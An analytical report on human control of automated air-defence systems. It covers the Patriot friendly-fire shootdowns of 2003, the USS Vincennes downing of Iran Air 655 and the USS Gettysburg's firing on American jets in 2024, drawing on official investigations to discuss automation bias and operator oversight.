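Phalanx has an automatic and a manual mode against air targets, and crews can control it from a local or a remote panel, according to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another Navy training text. Watts writes that once a crew has put it in automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Yet in 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question for Britain's Ministry of Defence, said that even with Phalanx a human had to authorise weapons release. Both accounts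 can be true if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorisation, though a reader of the minister's answer might easily have thought that someone approved each burst.

The land-based version of Phalanx raises the same question. British military doctrine, as quoted by Bode and Watts, allows it to destroy incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". Rockets and mortar bombs fly in arcs that piloted aircraft do not follow, so a rule can distinguish them fairly well, but helicopters and transport planes may use the same base all day. The United States has explained to the UN talks on autonomous weapons how the system's automation works and what its operators do. Watts recommends that presentation as a possible model for British disclosures.

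There is less evidence about Iron Dome's controls. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report that discussed both Phalanx and Iron Dome described the human role as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that both systems allowed human override. Because accepting a plan and overriding one are different tasks, these descriptions do not establish whether an Iron Dome battery fires if the operator does nothing.

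The display can matter as much as the operating mode. Thales, which makes the French Crotale missile system, says that radar shows only that something is flying, while an infrared camera lets the crew see whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera helps only if the weather is clear enough and the crew has time to look.

### What the catalogue of 28 systems found

Bode and Watts gathered public information of this kind on 28 systems: 11 short-range defences, 11 area defences and six built to stop ballistic missiles. They chose systems to cover all three types, the leading developers, and designs from the 1970s to the present. They also included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had judged unproblematic, and types of system that had shot down airliners. Because the sample was not random, it can show that a practice is widespread, but percentages calculated from it would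 mean little.

Bode and Watts described each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them, but did not score its level of automation. Where they could, they also gave the time from detection to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system could track and engage at once, as rough indicators of human control. Earlier datasets had used codes. One from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute covered 56 air defence systems, and the researcher Heather Roff coded 284 weapons from five exporting countries, mapping 18 capabilities.

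Five short-range systems, including Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, had reported response times of around six seconds. Russia's S-400 reportedly took 9 to 10 seconds and could engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing India's ballistic missile defence described a system that might need a person only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts concluded that the general trend appeared to be towards less meaningful human control in some targeting decisions.

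The descriptions support that conclusion better than the two figures do. Response time measures how fast a system can fire, and in a mode that requires consent, faster processing gives the crew more time to check. A system that can engage 36 targets might still need a person to approve each one.

Bode and Watts acknowledge weaknesses in their sources, which were manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks, databases and the press. A company may exaggerate automation to impress buyers, a ministry may play it down for the public, and neither is likely to publicise failed tests. The word "autonomous" sometimes means only that a battery can fight without help from the rest of the network. Most importantly, the orders that determine when a crew may use an automatic mode are often secret and change with the conflict. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative, and they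 left out some systems, such as Russia's A-135, because too little information was available.

Descriptions of Patriot can be confusing because they differ on how much the system leaves to the operator. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that only the final launch decision required a person. Hawley wrote that Patriot could apply lethal force with "little or minimal direct human oversight". The first description sounds like the semiautomatic mode in the 1987 manual, and the second sounds like the automatic mode.

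Bode and Watts extended their work in 2023 to loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes how a manufacturer of these weapons also changed its account. The Turkish company STM had advertised its Kargu-2 as having autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performed its missions.

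The same paper relies on the 2021 catalogue when it returns to air defence, which Bode regards as a precedent for other weapons. According to the paper, operators have little time to decide, poorly understand how the system works, and may have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act very quickly.

Bode places Crotale's operator "on the loop", but in the description she quotes, from a trade website, the operator can override the computer's choice of sensor, which is a much smaller power than stopping a shot.

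### Can a commander decide in advance?

The American argument is that commanders can exercise judgment beforehand. One could extend it to claim that a commander who sets the area, the type of target and the period of automatic fire has already decided on each shot that follows.

The claim is strongest when the sea is empty, the threat is known and the crew is well prepared. Suppose a warship's officers know which missile the enemy will use and spend an afternoon writing a narrow rule for it. The crew has rehearsed with that exact rule, including cases where it fails, and the captain enables automatic fire for only 20 minutes. The officers may well have made a better judgement when writing the rule than anyone could make in ten seconds during an attack.

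Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. Its reasons were that the systems worked "within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments", targeted munitions instead of people, and allowed an override.

But conditions can change after the commander has set the rule. Bode and Watts credit the researcher Maya Brehm with pointing out two factors that their indicators do not cover: how long a system stays in automatic mode, and how many targets it can engage before a person next intervenes.

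A simple calculation shows why duration matters. Suppose that harmless aircraft that happen to meet the rule arrive at random, at an average of *λ* per hour. The chance that at least one arrives during *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

If one arrives every 100 hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving is about 0.3 per cent over 20 minutes, 21 per cent over a day and 81 per cent over a week. The commander may have taken equal care in all three cases, but a rule that was reasonable for a short raid becomes dangerous if nobody switches it off.

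Weather can undermine a rule too, even when traffic stays the same. CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, reproduces data from 20 US Navy live-fire exercises in which environmental conditions changed the range at which Aegis radars established a track by as much as three to four times. With the interceptor and processing time from the earlier timing example, tracking a missile that flies at 300 metres per second from 60 kilometres away leaves 168 seconds, enough for 16 ten-second reviews. Tracking it from 20 kilometres leaves 34 seconds, enough for three. A commander who allowed automatic fire because the crew would have plenty of time to veto mistakes may no longer have that safeguard.

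Setting rules beforehand gives a commander control, but only over the situations the rules anticipate. If the situation changes, the commander keeps control only if someone notices and can alter the rules in time.

During a battle, Patriot's 1987 controls let operators switch identification areas on and off, change the set of point values, or withdraw a criterion for calling tracks hostile. Operators could also put a block of airspace on "weapons hold" if, say, an airliner strayed towards it. That would protect the airliner from automatic fire even if the software had mislabelled it, without the crew having to catch the error on each track. But the crew would then have to fire manually at any missile coming through the same airspace.

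## The Patriot friendly-fire investigations of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board reported that commanders had sent the batteries to stop ballistic missiles and allowed them to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Their mission did not include fighting aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so any warplane on a Patriot screen belonged to the coalition.

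### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

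The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the computer displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track by IFF and received no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire on their own authority, and the RAF board found that they had complied with the rules.

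The board was more critical of the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. They covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its own base met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The first figure may be the time available and the second the time the crew took, which would fit their training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

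The crew had few ways to correct the label sooner. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. They could query aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the poor connection to headquarters might have made those codes harder to obtain.

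The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. It passed a check before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The board counted the absence of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have helped if the failure disabled every mode.

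The board named eight such factors, including the transponder and the route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, gave the public a simpler explanation. It concluded that a transponder failure had caused the system to misidentify the aircraft and that the Patriot crew had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had broken no rules, but it traced the error to the people who had set the criteria, planned the route and sent a battery into action without its radios.

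### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar, Fox News reported, citing CENTCOM. Nobody was hurt. The Patriot crew never fired, so nobody had to authorise a shot. The Los Angeles Times described the lock as preparation for firing. Published accounts leave out how the computer had labelled the F-16, what the crew saw and how long they had.

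The pilot also lacked information, because a cockpit warning can show that a missile radar is tracking the aircraft without showing whose radar it is. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have taken the Patriot for an Iraqi system. The Air Force also maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American, according to an article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Other pilots knew that Patriot was a danger to them, and one F-16 pilot was openly glad that the Army now had "one radar they can't target us with any more". Several had responded to a radar lock by releasing chaff, which confuses radar, manoeuvring hard and calling airborne controllers to make the battery break the lock.

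The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared an anti-radiation missile, and such an attack did occur, but the missile came from an American aircraft. A battery that fires at whatever resembles an anti-radiation missile gives pilots a reason to attack its radar first, and each such attack gives the next battery a reason to fire sooner.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but required them to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted another check before any engagement.

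Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to CENTCOM's findings, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported White's aircraft to the battalion command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post marked it as one. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the target was a missile. The command post ordered two missiles launched, and White was killed.

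According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), the computer showed what looked convincingly like a ballistic missile, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself within seconds. Pressing one more key would have shown the crew whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the second battery but left before that night, and he relied on Army sources for this account.

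Accounts differ on who decided to fire. CENTCOM held that the command post ordered the launch. According to Hawley, the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. Riggs's sources also say that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. If they and Hawley are right, nobody knowingly authorised the shot. The new safeguard required a human action, but the person who took it did not realise it would fire the weapon.

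It is also unclear what the radars had detected. CENTCOM concluded that the crews had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes it corresponded to no real object. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and picked up White's aircraft instead. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. If Hawley is right, better IFF would not prevent this kind of error, because an IFF reply can only correct the label on a real aircraft's track.

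White's wingman narrowly escaped being shot down too. Riggs reports that on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the second F/A-18's label changed from unknown object to ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but they had more time, and officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held their fire.

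### Warnings before the war

Patriot was already showing false missiles weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an incoming missile appeared on the screens. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer reported the false tracks to higher command every day, but Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles.

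A Patriot unit in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, acknowledged that units across the region had not shared information about such anomalies. It also reported that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings loaded into Patriot or how these affected the air battle. A crew with so little knowledge would have had trouble foreseeing that a descending bomber could meet the system's criteria for a missile.

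### The Defense Science Board's findings

In its public summary, the Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. This was not a surprise, since many training exercises had shown the same problem, and the board was "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a proper repair.

Patriot batteries were also cut off from the wider air picture. The communication links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft were "simply not there", though planners tended to assume they were in place. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

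The third shortfall was the largely automatic operating protocol discussed earlier, along with the displays and software that supported it.

The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board called eight of these engagements successes, based on observations from other sensors, and considered the ninth a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed that all nine missiles had been destroyed. A CENTCOM spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that batteries let another six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were likely to land. The nine missiles were slower than the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War and did not break up in flight as Scuds had, but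 their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made them harder targets.

None of the attacking missiles killed anyone in the coalition or did any damage. The habit of engaging early may have contributed to that success as well as to the friendly fire, which limits what one can conclude from the friendly fire alone. A crew that demanded more proof might have spared the Tornado, but it might also have fired too late at a real missile on another night.

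### The Army Research Laboratory's assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had got into this position. He described the operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable staff and watched Patriot crews train.

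Vane made the request because two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, had hit friendly aircraft. The underlying rate is very uncertain with so few engagements. If we treat the 11 as a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The risk to each friendly flight was also far smaller than 18 per cent, which is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft.

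Hawley traced the errors to the system's design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, with little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train people for them. Over about 25 years, upgrades changed the operator's job from controlling the system to supervising it. Tests repeatedly showed that the software misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the problem or cover it in training, and assumed without checking that operators would compensate.

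In Hawley's view, the Gulf War made matters worse because Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army that it could rely on the automatic mode. The Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds but eventually reduced its claim to 24, the Los Angeles Times reported, and a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. The Army also cut training and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its board of inquiry criticised training for relying on "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited preparation.

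Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A crew can veto a bad shot only if it recognises that the shot is bad. Operators who know the procedures but not how the software fails will approve the same shots that the system would have fired on its own.

He had written much of this in 1992, in an unpublished paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode. An investigator who read it after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The warning came 11 years before the events, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation developed afterwards, but it could not show how often such errors would occur.

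The behaviour of other crews complicates the argument. If Riggs's sources are right, one crew held fire on White's wingman despite orders to launch, and another disregarded 15 displayed missiles. Both had presumably received much the same training as other crews, but one had more time and the other had just learned how badly the display could mislead. This suggests that operators can quickly regain real control once they know about a specific fault. Hawley himself argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system, and that the Army had instead told them to trust it without question.

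He is less sure that training can solve the whole problem. By 2017 he doubted whether anyone could define "adequately trained" for such a job, because people are very poor at staying alert through long quiet periods. Later experiments can test that claim more directly. He still considered automation clearly necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, where operators who insisted on controlling each step could be overwhelmed. But he objected that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

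### Whether IFF and better networks would have been enough

Official statements put more weight on equipment. When the Army announced its first improvements in December 2004, it described satellite radios and better software, and assured the public that operators received "extensive training in a highly realistic" environment. The board of inquiry judged that training harshly, but in a classified report. The Defense Science Board was more balanced, criticising the operating protocol as well as IFF and communications.

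The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. The case that IFF would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown is much weaker. If the track came from interference, White's transponder could have replied correctly without affecting it.

Better networks would also have had mixed results. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was isolated, and the RAF board thought that access to wider information about the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. On the night White died, two batteries and a command post were in contact, and they took one another's mistaken reports as confirmation. A better link would have helped them only if it had provided independent evidence, such as a flight plan or a track from a different kind of radar.

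Both shootdowns might have been prevented if the Patriot crews had had a reason to doubt the computer's label and time to act on it. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado. If the crew had checked the flight data over Karbala, they might have recognised the missile track as false, as White's wingman apparently did, although a track produced by interference might also have shown a missile's speed. The evidence therefore supports Hawley's emphasis on operators more strongly for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado, where the faulty transponder and loose criteria had already left the Patriot crew with very misleading information.

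### Patriot and Aegis compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis. The two services run similar systems in different ways, which gives some idea of how much organisation matters. The systems offer similar modes, but Aegis crews can switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks separately.

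The larger differences between Patriot and Aegis are in staffing and instructions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and two people in a van ran the battery's engagements. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to have aircraft investigate a silent contact. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine's decisions and the Navy on its sailors'.

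They also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. This presumably refers to the Tornado, since Hawley says Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18. If so, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in both modes.

The Navy's instructions encouraged less scepticism than the comparison suggests. The same 1991 manual told crews that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would also have fired on the Tornado. The Navy has also made such errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew misread correct information and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets and hit one. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators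 found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

Larger teams have more chances to catch a mistake, but we cannot estimate from these cases how often they do. Ships and land batteries face different traffic and threats, and nobody has published error rates that would allow a fair comparison.

### Reforms and later tests

As a first remedy after White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, required batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas the batteries defended, so nobody learned how much the restriction might have weakened the defence. Similar limits still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. According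 to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

The US Army also gave battalion command posts satellite radio links to the headquarters that identified aircraft and authorised engagements, and it improved the software that classifies and matches tracks. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for the Tornado to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that this work was under way.

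The most ambitious American reform moved the decision to fire from the two-person van to a new fire coordination centre at the battalion command post. The centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, would bring together more people and information, but it was still unproven that its staff could make better decisions in the few seconds available.

The Army tried out the centre in an operational test of new Patriot software, after a training period from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Dropped tracks, mismatched tracks, lost network connections and simulated friendly fire recurred. Hawley called the friendly fire "all-too-frequent" but gave no numbers. The crews had not reached their training goals beforehand, so the test was not a fair measure of the new centre and software, but it did show that the new equipment still needed skilled operators. The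 Army's own evaluators concluded that operators of the upgraded system needed more than the existing training standard provided. The request to release the software to units nevertheless left out most of these problems.

Training improved in some respects. By 2017 instructors were using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching soldiers to question the computer's labels. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. Similar mistakes kept appearing in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board had asked for training with "unbriefed surprises" because crews who have practised only the errors of 2003 may not recognise a different one.

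Wartime use since then provides only poor evidence of whether the reforms worked. Ukraine lost its first F-16 in August 2024, and some reports blamed a Ukrainian Patriot battery. Trench Art describes those reports as unconfirmed, and without an established cause, the loss is not evidence for or against the reforms.

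## Warship incidents: human error, faulty data and automatic guns

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with computers falsely reporting missiles. Faulty or missing data have misled warship crews too, but ships have also hit the wrong target because people misread correct data, or because an automatic gun fired at anything that matched its settings. In the clearest case of misreading, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

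### Vincennes: what Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis recorded the ship's radar and IFF data second by second, and most of the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. The report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), also includes separate opinions by General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

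Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10.17 a.m. local time, 27 minutes late. Airliners shared the airport with Iranian fighters. The *Vincennes* was 47 nautical miles away and had been fighting Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Before anyone had examined the new track, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. Crist later said he would have the order corrected.

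About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification announced a military IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis had received only the airliner's civil code. Fogarty's team thought the military reply could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor's IFF unit did not follow the track he had selected, so for almost 90 seconds it kept querying the airport as the airliner flew away. Radio signals also travelled unusually far over the water in that day's weather. An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen, and only one officer questioned the label.

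The captain, Will Rogers, told his regional commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might emit. From about 15 miles, the altitude reports he received were also wrong.

| | Aegis recordings | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing from about 11,000 feet to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending; several recalled 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch |
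| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |
| IFF | Civil code only | Civil code and an F-14's military code |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Veering out of its path into an attack position |

One petty officer was the main source of the altitude reports, although his own console showed a steady climb. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused the range and altitude figures, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the evidence to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Later recollections were also unreliable. One sailor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea.

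### Why human approval did not prevent the error

Several people had to act before the *Vincennes* could fire. Rogers obtained the regional commander's agreement and turned the firing key himself, and two more operators had to complete the launch. One of them pressed the wrong buttons several times. The other requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before his colleague finished authorising the shot. Such steps make an accidental launch unlikely, but none required anyone to recheck the aircraft's identity.

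The approvals also rested on the same few spoken reports. The regional commander had no time to verify what the ship told him. Rogers was directing the fight with the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment about the room. He left the tracking of aircraft to his senior air-defence adviser, who accepted junior sailors' reports without reading the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers could not catch the error by looking at them.

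The officer who doubted the F-14 label jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS *Sides* had judged the same aircraft harmless because of its path, the absence of radar signals and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. Two of his sailors thought it was a regular pilgrimage flight. The two crews cannot be compared fairly, because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading towards it, but the captain's judgement does show that the available data supported another interpretation.

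Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. In this case, people added errors to a largely accurate machine record. One automatic identification rule then active on the *Vincennes* applied only to aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, far beyond the limits of Flight 655's Airbus. Censors removed other rules from the public report, so we cannot be sure that the ship would have held fire in an automatic mode.

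Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and this aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and ignored the ship's warnings. Correcting the altitude alone might therefore not have been enough, but Crowe's argument leaves out the combined effect of the errors. An aircraft climbing inside an airway and sending only a civil code would have looked much more like an airliner than the one the crew described.

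The recordings are strong evidence of how the aircraft flew, but they did not capture what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their displays. The judgements about blame deserve more caution, because they came from the same chain of command that had agreed to the shot. The U.S. Department of Defense found no culpable conduct by American personnel, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. According to the same report, the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during that fight.

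### Gettysburg: how friendly jets became unknown tracks

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* carried a far newer version of Aegis, with more sensors and data links to combine, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it fired on two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea and destroyed one. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Its official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means pressing a warning until someone acts on it.

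The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. A member of the group's staff told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

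The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Many of the sailors on watch did not know when the jets were due to leave and return. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Air Force Times reported that this surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, in The War Zone, cites an American official who said the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time.

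Several systems could have shown that the returning jets were friendly, but most of them were working poorly:

- The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old replies, left out encrypted ones, or failed to match them with tracks from the ship's wider sensor network.
- Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft automatically share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shooting, but investigators still listed a fault in the messages that aircraft use to report their own position and identity.
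- The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- An E-2D, a radar aircraft that watches over the group, had a fault in its own radar.

If a ship has four independent checks and each fails one time in ten, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 occasions. The *Gettysburg*'s crew could not count on those odds, because some of the faults had persisted for weeks and the helicopter landing was routine, so several checks could fail on the same night without an extraordinary coincidence.

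The watch in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs a battle, also changed as the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming sailors did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. They saw the Super Hornets as unknown tracks and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the missing IFF replies seemed to be much stronger evidence of hostile tracks than they were.

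Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reported that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The system had labelled the jets "unknown", which was incomplete but not false. The crew showed automation bias by assuming that a working system would have recognised friendly jets, and they concluded that these were the threat they expected.

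### Two missiles and almost five minutes without an order

At 11.25 p.m. GMT the *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier to land. Its two airmen at first thought the ship was shooting at a drone. They ejected when they saw the missile turn towards them, just before it destroyed the aircraft. Rescuers recovered both from the sea.

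The ship fired at another Super Hornet within about a minute. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's crew had just seen the first jet explode. The pilot lit the afterburners, kept a hand on the ejection handle and asked his weapons officer to wait one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Aviationist puts the distance at 100 feet, which is consistent with that account because a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire on it.

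People elsewhere in the group realised almost at once that something was wrong. At 11.25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had called a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who oversees the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to stop, according to Air Force Times. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

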